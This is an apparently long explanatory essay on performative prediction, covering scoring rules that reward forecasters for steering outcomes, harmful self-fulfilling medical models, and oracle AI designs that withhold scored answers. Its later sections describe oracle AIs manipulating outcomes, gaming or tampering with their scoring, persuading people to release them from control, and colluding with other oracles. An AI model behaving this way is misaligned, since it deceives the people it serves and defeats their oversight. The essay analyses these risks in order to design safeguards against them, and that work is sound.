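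Perdomo gives a milder example of how uninformative a multicalibrated predictor can be. The chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a slightly higher number can pass, to any desired precision, every bounded test that varies continuously with the forecast p. The event happens half the time, and the Brier score is about 0.25. This matches the variance of the outcomes, so the forecasts explain none of it. No fixed forecast would score appreciably worse, while always publishing 0% or always 100% would score 0.01.

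Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them. That follows if the goal is a low Brier score. But a score of 0.01 is no better evidence of knowledge than a higher one, because a forecaster can get it by announcing that the event will never happen, or that it always will, when readers respond by making the forecast come true. Perdomo also proves that passing the right calibration tests makes a predictor performatively stable.

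### Warnings that look like mistakes

Influence can also ruin the record of a good forecaster. Suppose an engineer correctly estimates that a dam has an 80% chance of failing this winter. The engineer publishes the warning, and the owner's repairs cut the risk to 10%. The expected Brier score of the warning is

(0.8 − 0.1)² + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.58.

If the engineer had sealed the forecast and nobody had repaired the dam, the expected score would have been 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Publishing the forecast probably saves the dam but gives the engineer a much worse score than someone who answers 50% to every question. Publishing 10% would not have helped, because the owner would have had no reason to act, and a 10% forecast for an 80% risk has an expected score of 0.65.

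If an alarmist gives an 80% chance of failure to dams whose actual chance was always 10%, and everyone ignores the warnings, the alarmist's expected score is also 0.58. A scorekeeper cannot tell this record from the engineer's. *Social Prediction*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the same pattern in early warning systems for schools. If such a system works, its predictions should be self-defeating.

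A failed prediction can also be a sign of harm. Zezulka and Genin's *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* discusses a model that estimates how likely pneumonia patients are to die. In its data, patients with asthma had a lower risk because doctors had always sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors began to admit only the patients whom the model rated as high-risk, they would send asthmatics home and more of them would die. The low-risk predictions would then fail, and the hospital would at least discover that something was wrong, whereas a self-fulfilling prediction of high risk would give it no such signal.

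### Accurate models that harm patients

Medical researchers commonly judge a prediction model by its accuracy, and many recommend checking its accuracy again once doctors are using it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows what this second check can establish.

"When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies" takes as its main example a cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to dying patients. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre withholds the treatment from patients who would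 have benefited and gives it to those who would not.

As an invented example of how this affects the model's record, suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. Without it, 70% and 20% do. The model was trained on data from a time when everyone received radiotherapy, so it predicts 70% and 40%.

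| | Before the model is used | After |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Survival, all patients | 55% | 45% |
| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.205 |

AUC, a standard measure of discrimination, is the probability that the model gives a higher chance of survival to a randomly chosen patient who lived than to a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Here both AUC and the Brier score improve because more patients die.

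Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this is not a freak result. They consider patients who fall into two groups, a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one, and a new rule that treats only those whose predicted probability is above a threshold. If the hospital treats the patients with the best prospects, and the treatment harms neither group, then AUC can never fall after the model is introduced. This holds whether the model discriminated well or badly in the original data. Whether the patients are better or worse off depends on what the hospital did before:

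| Patients treated under the new rule | Previous rule | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with good prospects | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those with good prospects | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The new rule changes the treatment of only one group, so AUC rises only if the gap between the groups' outcomes widens. Either patients with good prospects did even better or those with poor prospects did even worse, depending on the previous rule. In the radiotherapy example, the hospital used to treat everyone, so only the outcomes of patients with poor prospects can have changed. The last row also includes the medical equivalent of the dam example, in which doctors begin to treat high-risk patients, the treatment works, and AUC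 falls. A hospital that relied on accuracy might therefore withdraw the model.

The researchers also simulated a range of treatment effects, including treatments that helped one group and harmed the other. Even without extreme assumptions, the simulations produced harmful models whose AUC rose, in some cases by more than 0.1.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on pre-deployment data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, either the treatment did not change or it has no effect. A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore made no difference to outcomes. In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would find a problem, since the model predicts 40% survival for patients of whom only 20% survive. But calibration would also fail if the model had helped those patients, so a failed check shows that outcomes changed but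 not whether they improved. Developers usually respond to poor calibration by retraining the model. The retrained model would predict 20%, regain its calibration and improve its Brier score to 0.185, and the centre would go on withholding the treatment.

These theorems cover a deliberately simple setting, with two groups and a previous rule that treated all patients alike. Their negative conclusion applies more widely, because one realistic counterexample is enough to show that good accuracy after deployment does not prove a model safe. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency on monitoring AI software mostly covers predictive performance, and they recommend tracking treatment decisions and patients' outcomes instead, ideally in a trial that gives the model to a random subset of caregivers. Comparing outcomes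 before and after deployment provides weaker evidence, since other things may have changed at the same time.

### What is wrong with a true prediction

An obvious objection to some self-fulfilling predictions is that they harm someone. King and Mertens (2023) argue in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* that the truth of a self-fulfilling prediction also conceals mistakes.

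In one thought experiment, police captains receive daily predictions of where crime will be high, but a software bug makes the predictions random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted areas, where they record more crime because more of them are there to see it. After a month, the predictions look good and the captain trusts them more. Another captain rotates officers through the predicted areas without changing their number, finds that the predictions do not match the crime figures, and starts looking for the fault. A third, who wants to spare officers stress, keeps them away from the predicted areas. Recorded crime there falls, and this captain also learns that something is wrong. Only the first captain gets no sign of the error, though all three receive the same worthless forecasts.

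In this example, the amount of crime need not change. King and Mertens distinguish predictions that affect the thing predicted from those that affect how people measure it. A teacher who expects a student to do well may set harder work, so the student learns more, or may only mark the student's essays more generously. Either effect can improve a forecaster's record, so a scorekeeper has to ask who decided that the event had happened and whether they had seen the forecast.

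The first captain made what King and Mertens call a process mistake, which is to treat something as independent of one's own actions when it is not. Such mistakes make it hard to hold anyone responsible, because the analysts can say they only made predictions and the police can say they only acted on them. The mistake can then recur if the captain relies more heavily on the predictions because they came true, or if the analysts use the new crime figures as data for their next predictions.

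Some self-fulfilling predictions involve no such mistake. BMJ's *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter* (2021) describes Chris, a patient who dies after doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life-sustaining treatment. The doctors know that their prognosis will affect the outcome. But as King and Mertens point out, each such death removes the evidence that could have proved the prognosis wrong. Doctors who trust a test more because its predictions of death keep coming true are treating a lack of feedback as a success.

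Khosrowi and van Basshuysen's *Making a Murderer* raises a similar worry about tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A tool rates someone as high-risk, a court sends them to prison, and prison itself leads them to commit further crimes. The prediction is then correct, but for the wrong reason. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that research on the ethics of algorithms has paid much attention to bias and discrimination but little to this problem, and that developers, users, regulators and policy-makers have new responsibilities as a result.

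### When influence is the purpose

Many forecasters want to change what happens. Zezulka and Genin argue that this is normal in hospitals and public services. For example, a hospital predicts deaths from pneumonia in order to prevent them. Such forecasts would be pointless if they met the ideal of predicting outcomes without influencing them.

They also reject the policy of publishing whichever forecast will come true. Suppose outsiders bet on which pneumonia patients will die, and doctors start using the bets to decide whom to admit. If the bettors rate asthmatics as low-risk, doctors send them home and many die. If the bettors rate asthmatics as high-risk, doctors treat them intensively and most survive. The bettors can be right only by naming a moderate risk that leads to moderate care. That forecast comes true, but it leaves the asthmatics worse off than an inaccurate high-risk rating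 would have.

There are objections to choosing forecasts for their effects, even if that example might seem to favour it. *Performative Paternalism* quotes critics who say that influence "is never a legitimate purpose for a model" and that it threatens democratic decision-making. The essay replies that manipulating people through a model's forecasts could conceivably be justified under some conditions. Zezulka and Genin raise a more practical objection. They imagine analysts who want to narrow the gap between men's and women's job prospects, and who adjust their predictions so that caseworkers will offer more women training. The caseworkers notice the shift, stop believing the figures and begin to correct for the suspected bias, which undoes the effect. The forecasts are also useless in an argument about who should get training, because the analysts have already built their own answer into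 them.

Zezulka and Genin propose instead that forecasters say more clearly what a forecast means. "This patient is high-risk" could mean that the patient will probably die whatever the doctors do, or unless they intervene, or if they carry on as usual. Forecasters would give separate estimates of what will happen with and without the intervention. The engineer could report an 80% risk of the dam failing without repairs and a 10% risk with them, and both figures would still be correct after the owner acted on them. But the owner can only repair the dam or leave it alone, so what happens that winter can test only one of the estimates.

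## What accuracy scores reward when forecasts move outcomes

Proper scoring rules reward honesty on the assumption that the forecast cannot affect the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, trace this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) still makes it when using proper scores to reward written advice. When a forecast can affect the event, a forecaster can often get a better expected score by publishing a probability they know to be wrong.

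### The best forecast for the concert

In the concert example, a published forecast of p makes the chance of a sell-out R(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p, and only 60% is self-consistent. Suppose that the newspaper knows this and wants the lowest possible Brier score. Its expected score is

(p − R(p))² + R(p)(1 − R(p)) = 0.2p² − 0.32p + 0.36,

which is lowest at p = 0.32/0.4 = 0.8. The newspaper should therefore publish 80%, although it knows that the chance of a sell-out will then be 68%.

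| Published forecast | Chance of a sell-out | Squared error, (p − R)² | Unpredictability, R(1 − R) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 70% | 64% | 0.004 | 0.230 | 0.234 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.014 | 0.218 | 0.232 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.032 | 0.202 | 0.234 |
| 100% | 76% | 0.058 | 0.182 | 0.240 |

A newspaper that says every concert is certain to sell out gets as good an accuracy score as one that publishes the correct 60% chance, even though about a quarter of the concerts it calls certain don't sell out.

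The slope of the expected score explains why exaggeration pays:

slope = 2(p − R(p)) + R′(p)(1 − 2p),

where R′ is the slope of the response function. The first term is the effect of changing the report while the chance of a sell-out stays fixed. The second is the effect of moving that chance, which is steering. At 60% the first term is zero and the second is −0.08, so a slightly higher forecast improves the score. Publishing 61% creates a squared error of only 0.00004 but makes the event more predictable by about 0.0008. The two terms cancel at 80%.

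Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, solved the problem for any linear response of this kind. If s is the self-consistent forecast and the slope α is below ½, the best report is

s + α(2s − 1)/(2 − 4α),

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the formula goes outside that range. With s = 0.6 and α = 0.4, it gives 80%. The forecaster exaggerates upwards if s is above 50% and downwards if it is below. Exaggeration can go all the way to certainty. With the same slope of 0.4, a self-consistent forecast of 70% becomes a report of 100%.

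Some readers react the other way. In Chan's example, supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win an election stay home, which makes the result closer. The best report is then more cautious than the truth, because a confident one would make the event harder to predict.

Chan also considered auditing the forecaster, with an expected penalty that grows with the squared gap between the report and the true probability. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, no penalty removes the distortion completely, though a large one can make it small. To bring the concert forecast within one percentage point of 60%, the penalty would have to be almost four times as steep as the Brier score's penalty for error. Paying a flat fee and relying on the audit alone makes honest reporting the forecaster's best strategy. But the auditor must already know a good deal about the true probability to measure the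 gap, and Chan points out that it is unclear how anyone would impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

### Why extreme outcomes score well

Other strictly proper scoring rules share this property with the Brier score. Under any scoring rule, a report receives one score if the event happens and another if it does not. Its expected score is a weighted average of the two, so it plots as a straight line against the event's true probability. If the rule is proper, an honest forecaster's expected score, G, follows the highest of these lines at every probability. The upper edge of a set of straight lines can only bend upwards, so G is a convex function of the probability. If the rule is strictly proper, G is strictly convex, so it is highest at 0% or 100% and has no peak in between.

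This curvature is useful when forecasts have no influence, because it rewards forecasters for finding out which events are nearly certain. A forecaster whose forecasts have influence can get the same reward by making events nearly certain. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (Treutlein, Hudson and colleagues, 2022) is an earlier version of the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues. It proves that for any self-consistent forecast strictly between 0% and 100%, either every higher self-consistent forecast scores better or every lower one does.

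If the rule treats the two outcomes alike, the forecaster prefers whichever self-consistent forecast makes the outcome most predictable. Other proper rules favour a particular outcome. A Brier score with an extra point whenever there is no bank run is still proper, because a forecaster with no influence can't affect the bonus. But a forecaster with influence would prefer a self-consistent forecast of a 10% chance of a run to one of 90%. A bonus for runs would reverse that preference. Whoever chooses the rule therefore also chooses which outcome to encourage, perhaps without realising it.

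In the bank-run example, the self-consistent forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected score of 0.09 under the plain Brier score, but a forecaster can do better with a forecast that isn't self-consistent. A forecaster judged only on accuracy would announce a 100% chance of a run, because that report makes the actual chance 94.6% and gives the best expected score, 0.054. The best report on the safe side, about 3%, scores 0.078.

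Treutlein and colleagues compare the forecaster to a trader in a betting market. The trader buys contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, at every price up to their honest estimate of its probability. If buying one more contract at a slight loss makes the event more likely, it also raises the value of the contracts the trader already holds, which can cover the loss. The trader therefore stops buying at a price above the event's real probability. An oracle AI that maximises a proper score has the same incentive, so it chooses between outcomes much as an agent would, even if its only action is to state a probability.

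### How far the best report is from the truth

Setting the slope of the expected score to zero gives a general formula for the error in the best report, as long as that report is neither 0 nor 1:

p − R(p) = R′(p) × g(p)/g′(p),

where g is the slope of G and g′ is the slope of g. For the Brier score, g(p)/g′(p) = p − ½. In the concert example the error is 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.12, the gap between 80% and 68%.

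The error can be zero only if readers do not respond to small changes around that forecast, or if g is zero there, which for the Brier score means a forecast of exactly 50%. Either would be a coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the response function is drawn at random from a smooth distribution, the probability that the best report is a self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is zero. They also prove that every strictly proper rule fails for some response with a slope below 1, where exactly one self-consistent forecast exists. So even if a designer ensures that an oracle has only one self-consistent forecast and that it is harmless, they cannot count on the oracle to report it.

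The formula also limits the error to at most L/2 under the Brier score and about 0.22L under the logarithmic score, where L is the steepest slope of the response function. The distance from the self-consistent forecast can be larger than the error, by a factor of up to 1/(1 − L) when L is below 1. In the concert example, the best report under the logarithmic score is about 73%, which makes the chance of a sell-out 65%. That is an error of 8 percentage points, compared with 12 under the Brier score. The logarithmic score also never rewards a claim of certainty about an uncertain event, because the penalty for being wrong would be infinite.

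Oesterheld and colleagues simulated how large the errors could get. With two outcomes and a linear response, the worst errors matched the bounds exactly for slopes up to ½. At a slope of ½, a forecaster can get its best expected Brier score by reporting 100% for an event that then has only a 75% chance of happening. Under the logarithmic score, a slope of ¼ produced errors of up to about 5 percentage points.

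With five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random response functions and found the best report for 948 of them; the rest took too long to compute. The average error was 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors across the five outcomes. Half of the errors exceeded 0.076 and a quarter exceeded 0.138. The size of the error correlated more strongly with the position of the self-consistent forecast (0.41) than with the strength of the influence (0.31).

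These figures depend on how the researchers chose the responses, and most of their random responses were strong. The researchers also assumed that the forecaster knows the response function perfectly. The simulations show that large errors can occur without a contrived example, but they do not measure how often forecasters face responses like these.

### Changing the scoring rule

If there are only two outcomes, a better scoring rule can make the error as small as its designer likes. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules in which g(p) grows as e^(Kp). Then g/g′ is 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most L/K. With K = 40, the best-scoring concert forecast is 61.7%, and the true chance of a sell-out is 60.7%.

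However, such a rule weights errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With K = 40, a small error matters about 800 times as much when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is one-half. A human expert might stand to gain millions of dollars in the first case and a few cents in the second, and an AI trained on the rule might hardly learn to predict events near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a given strength of influence, this disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, whichever proper rule the designer picks.

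These rules still favour extreme forecasts. In the bank-run example, the K = 40 rule leads the forecaster to report slightly above 90%, which is nearly accurate and makes a run very likely. The mirror-image rule would favour a low forecast, but the designer has to know in advance which extreme is better.

With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength. Consider a football match that can end in a home win, a draw or an away win. A forecast of two outcomes can only move up or down, but a forecast of three can also move in a direction that hardly changes the score for an honest forecast. If readers respond to such a move by making the match more predictable, the forecaster gains a lot and loses little. However, the minimum error established by the proof is small. For weak influence it is roughly 1.3% of L, so a slope of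 0.1 would guarantee an error of only about a tenth of a percentage point. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect rule for three outcomes, but not necessarily one that is good enough in practice.

Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring only the squared error, (p − R(p))², and leaving out the unpredictability of the event. Nobody can do this from a single outcome, because it doesn't reveal R(p). But if the newspaper publishes the same forecast for n similar concerts, and a fraction h of them sell out, then

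(h − p)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1)

equals the squared error on average, for any n of at least 2. The second term removes the part of the gap that is due to chance. A newspaper that always publishes 80% has an expected score of 0.0144 under this formula, while one that publishes 60% has an expected score of zero, which is the best possible.

This removes the reward for extreme outcomes, since 10%, 60% and 90% all score zero in the bank-run example, but it doesn't reward the forecaster for choosing the safest of the three. It also requires repeated events, so it would work for weekly concerts but not for a forecast of whether a particular government will fall.

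### Choosing a forecast without steering

The alternative is to keep an ordinary proper score and change how the forecaster uses it. Oesterheld and colleagues examine several methods that treat the event's probability as fixed while adjusting the report. Treating the probability as fixed removes the second term from the slope of the expected score, leaving 2(p − R(p)), which is zero only when the forecast is self-consistent.

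Retraining leaves out the second term because the newspaper doesn't consider how its next forecast will change the frequency of sell-outs. Training by small adjustments after each outcome also leaves it out, on average. Methods that try whole forecasts and keep whichever scores best, as some forms of reinforcement learning do, include it. Whether real AI models acquire an incentive to steer outcomes therefore depends on the training method as well as the scoring rule.

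No-regret learning is a more general version of the same idea. A forecaster's regret is the difference between their score and that of the best rival predicting the same events. The rival's forecasts are not published, so only the original forecaster's reports can influence those events. Suppose the newspaper always publishes 80%. Its expected score is 0.232, but a rival who privately says 68% about the same concerts expects 0.218. The newspaper's regret is therefore about 0.014 per concert, and never shrinks. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under certain continuity conditions, average regret goes to zero if and only if the average gap between p and R(p) does. If the rival's forecasts were published and changed the events, a forecaster with no regret would instead be one who steered events as well as possible.

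In a prediction market, each trader may have too little influence to make steering the event worthwhile. Oesterheld and colleagues model a market that publishes a weighted average of its traders' forecasts and gives each trader a proper score. A trader who supplies 1% of the average has only 1% of the market's influence over the event, but bears the full penalty for their own error. With the Brier score and equally weighted traders, the concert forecast would be 80% with one trader, 65% with two and 60.7% with ten.

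None of these methods selects a self-consistent forecast on the basis of its score. Oesterheld and colleagues think an AI that works this way would probably be safer, since it would report what it believes without pushing events towards any goal. It could still settle on a harmful forecast, as in the bank-run example.

### A hospital with a 70% threshold

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) distinguishes two risks of rewarding influential forecasters. The forecasters may push the world towards outcomes that are predictable but bad, and they may publish probabilities that no longer hold once people have reacted to them. Hudson's hospital example involves both risks.

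An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of death is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast for these patients can match the death rate it leads to. If the forecast is 70% or lower, they get no extra care and 90% die, and if it is higher, they get extra care and 20% die.

| Published risk of death | Extra care | Actual risk of death | Expected Brier score |
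|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 90% | 0.58 |
| 50% | No | 90% | 0.25 |
| 70% | No | 90% | 0.13 |
| 71% | Yes | 20% | 0.42 |
| 90% | Yes | 20% | 0.65 |

The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, the highest at which the unit still withholds care. The honest warning, that 90% of these patients will die unless the unit helps them, has the worst score in the table. A forecaster who publishes 70% instead of 90% improves the Brier score by 0.52 and causes 70 more deaths per 100 such patients.

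Better scoring methods do not help these patients. The logarithmic score also favours 70%. So does a score based only on the squared error, because a forecast of 70% is closer to the resulting death rate than any other forecast is to the death rate that would result from it. The newspaper's method of retraining would make the forecasts here alternate between 90% and 20% forever.

If the unit lowered its threshold, a forecaster who knew the new one would lower its forecast to match. If patients received care above a predicted risk of 60%, the best report would be exactly 60%, the highest possible without triggering care. The Brier score would reward the forecaster for triggering care only if the threshold were below 50%.

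A bonus for survival would change the outcome without making the forecast accurate. Suppose the forecaster gains an extra point for every patient who lives. The highest-scoring report in whole percentages is now 71%, which secures the extra care and saves most of the patients. But it overstates their actual risk by 51 percentage points, so it would badly mislead anyone who used it for another purpose, such as advising a family. The 90% forecast of a bank run, by contrast, is accurate but harmful.

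## Scoring forecasts that nobody has read, and answering with a range

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose scoring an oracle AI only on answers that nobody has read, so that no answer can affect the outcome used to score it.

### The counterfactual oracle

They call their design a counterfactual oracle because its answers describe what would happen if nobody saw them. Each question goes through these steps:

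1. A user asks about something that an automatic system can measure later, such as a company's profit or whether a bank run happens.
2. The oracle produces an answer.
3. A random draw, which the oracle cannot predict, decides whether to hide the answer. Hiding it is an erasure, and erasures are rare.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
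5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. The automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome, and rewards the oracle under a proper scoring rule.

The reward is therefore I × S(F, o), where o is the answer, F is the true value, S is the scoring rule, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. If erasures happen with probability e, the expected reward is

e × (expected value of S(F, o) after an erasure).

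The oracle cannot change e, and its answer cannot change F while hidden, so the usual argument for proper scoring rules applies. The best answer is therefore the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. The oracle would gain nothing by causing a bank run, because its reward is zero whenever depositors can read the answer. Adding a point for every bank that avoids a run would make no difference either.

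In the hospital example, the best-scoring public forecast was 70%, although 90% of the patients would die without extra care. Suppose the intensive care unit gives no extra care to patients without a forecast. A counterfactual oracle then answers 90%, the doctors act on the warning, and only 20% of the patients die. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want a prediction that turns out wrong because they acted on it.

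However, hiding forecasts leads to more deaths. If the hospital hides one forecast in a hundred, then among 10,000 such patients, 100 go without a forecast, and 90 of those die instead of 20.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecasts, the companies' profits ranged from 25 down to 0 in steps of 1. If people saw a company's forecast, its profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. They trained a small neural network only on the forecasts nobody saw, and its error on those fell to zero.

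Its error on the published forecasts stayed high because the network was still predicting the profits that companies would have made if nobody had seen the forecasts. Even if all 26 predictions are exactly right about those profits, their average squared error after publication is about 19, so anyone who judged this oracle by its public record would think it a poor forecaster.

### A numerical comparison

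A simpler simulation shows how the design differs from its alternatives. An oracle predicts a number between −5 and 5, and the outcome depends on the published prediction. The oracle's loss is the squared error. Predictions of −2 and 4 are self-consistent on average. A prediction of exactly 2.5 always has zero loss and stands for cheating, such as an answer that tricks people or breaks the scoring system. During an erasure, the system publishes 0 instead of the oracle's prediction, and the outcome averages 1.

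| How the oracle chooses its prediction | Prediction it settles on | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Averages all past outcomes | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in the rest | 16 at 4, 9 at −5 |
| Tries 11 whole numbers, keeps the best | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in the rest | 1 |
| Tries 101 numbers, keeps the best | 2.5 | 0 |
| Averages outcomes after erasures only | 1 | 1 if erased, 2 if published |

The oracle that averages all past outcomes ignores its own influence and does worst. The oracle with 101 numbers to try finds the cheat and uses it for the rest of the simulation. The counterfactual oracle, whose answers are erased on a tenth of the turns, quickly settles on 1. The cheat doesn't help this oracle because it only works if people see it.

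### Which causal link each mode cuts

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains the same design with a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. An AI system has an incentive to influence the state of the world if arrows lead from that state to the system's reward. It has the ability if arrows lead from its answer to that state. An ordinary question-answering system has both, because people read its answer, their reactions change the world, and the change can make the answer correct.

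A biased coin puts the counterfactual oracle into one of two modes. In "read mode", people see the answer, so it can influence the world, but the oracle gains nothing from this because its reward is always zero. In "reward mode", the oracle gets 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, but nobody reads the answer, so the oracle can't use it to influence the world and raise its reward.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) shows the design in a single diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer in the actual copy, but the reward depends only on the counterfactual copy, where nobody reads it.

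Such diagrams are reliable only if their arrows are correct and complete. If an oracle could tamper with the automatic scoring system, the designers would have left out an arrow from its answer to its reward.

### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke also worry that a very capable oracle could write an answer that persuades people to release it from human control. To reduce this risk, their low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". Designers who believe no five-bit message could be dangerous can allow 32 answers.

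People read every answer from this oracle, and it gets its reward after they have acted. To find out which of n shares will do best next week, for example, the designers could set the reward at

(n − r)/(n − 1),

where r is the chosen share's eventual rank. The best share earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers does not stop it from influencing outcomes. An oracle that can only answer "run" or "no run" could still start a bank run. In the simulation, the oracle that could choose from 11 whole numbers avoided the cheat only because 2.5 was not on its list.

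Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning the answer that would be best if the oracle output nothing is still best after it answers. Asking which of ten similar banks will fail first does not meet this condition, because naming a bank could make it the first to fail.

The low-bandwidth oracle can also handle questions whose answers nobody can look up. Suppose a funder wants to know which research project is most likely to succeed. The funder can support the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice does than the random one. The judgement of which project did better can be entirely subjective.

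### Conditions and costs

Both designs require episodic tasks, in which the oracle's reward depends only on the current question. An oracle whose reward also depended on later questions might give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together. Answers from several oracles could also be dangerous in combination. If a question has 1,024 possible answers, an operator might ask two oracles for five bits each, and the two halves could form a harmful message. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if the operator can check and reward one half before asking for the other.

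They also warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, think operators would be tempted to do it anyway, perhaps by rephrasing the question, because they usually want the answer.

Rubi and Johannes add that separate companies could cause the same problem unintentionally. They imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking its own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own answer but has to account for the effect of the other's.

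In the concert example, suppose two newspapers each use a counterfactual oracle, and readers who find no forecast in one look in the other. If neither publishes a forecast, the concert sells out half the time, so a single oracle would answer 50%. With two oracles, readers still see one forecast when the other is hidden, so the best answer for each is 0.36 plus 0.4 times the other's answer. Both settle at 60%, which is the self-consistent forecast. If each newspaper independently hides 1% of its forecasts, they rarely hide both at once, and the answer only falls to 59.8%. If both used the same random draw to decide when to hide forecasts, the answer would return to 50%.

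According to *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, oracles that can cooperate by predicting each other's reasoning could defeat both designs.

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the design in ordinary machine-learning terms. An erasure means that the current question becomes training data. Wei Dai quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano on why this choice should be random and made after the system answers. A system that cannot tell which answers will count as training data cannot behave well on those alone.

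Wei Dai nevertheless considers it misleading to call the two designs safe. Training might produce a system that pursues something other than accuracy on the current question. A hostile agent might one day control the reward, and an oracle that predicted this could start giving answers that suit that agent. An oracle's answers may also be poor or even harmful while it adapts to changes in the world.

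Learning through erasure is also slow. An oracle that hides 1% of its answers learns only from those questions, and it learns nothing from a ten-year forecast until the ten years are over. Some questions require an experiment. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment when the answer is erased, because otherwise the oracle can't get a meaningful score.

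In Holtman's version, people see every answer, so no patient has to go without a forecast. The oracle uses a learned model of the world to predict what would happen if people saw a blank screen instead. Because the model's training data contains no blank screens, Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which told them no more about the current question than a blank screen would. The model's predictions about blank screens remain untested, though erasing some real answers would test them directly.

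### Auditing a record by withholding forecasts

An auditor can also use random withholding to test an existing forecaster, human or AI. The forecaster records a forecast for each of many questions, and the auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to publish or seal each one. Nobody reads the sealed forecasts, so their score measures only foresight. Since only chance separates the published and sealed groups, a clear difference in how often the events happen is evidence that publication changed the outcomes.

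This could separate the weather service and the stock tipster described earlier, whose public records were identical.

| | Frequency after a 70% forecast | Frequency after a 30% forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather service, published | 70% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Weather service, sealed | 70% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Tipster, published | 70% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Tipster, sealed | 50% | 50% | 0.29 |

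An auditor has to compare public and sealed forecasts that state the same probability. Overall, half of the tipster's shares rise whether the forecasts are public or sealed, so comparing the overall frequencies would show no influence. At each stated probability, the auditor takes the public frequency minus the sealed frequency and divides it by the forecast minus the sealed frequency. The result is w, the fraction of the way that publication moves the outcome towards the forecast. For the tipster's 70% forecasts, w is (0.7 − 0.5)/(0.7 − 0.5) = 1.

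Such an audit needs many questions. To detect a change in frequency from a to b, the standard formula for the number of questions in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)]/(a − b)².

Using 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a nonexistent influence to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a shift from 50% to 60%, the formula gives 385 questions in each group, or 770 in total.

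| Shift caused by publication | Questions needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 91 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,562 |
| 50% to 51% | 39,237 |

An even split needs the fewest questions but withholds half of the forecasts. A forecaster who withheld only 1% would need about 19,900 questions to detect the shift from 50% to 60%, with 199 of the forecasts sealed.

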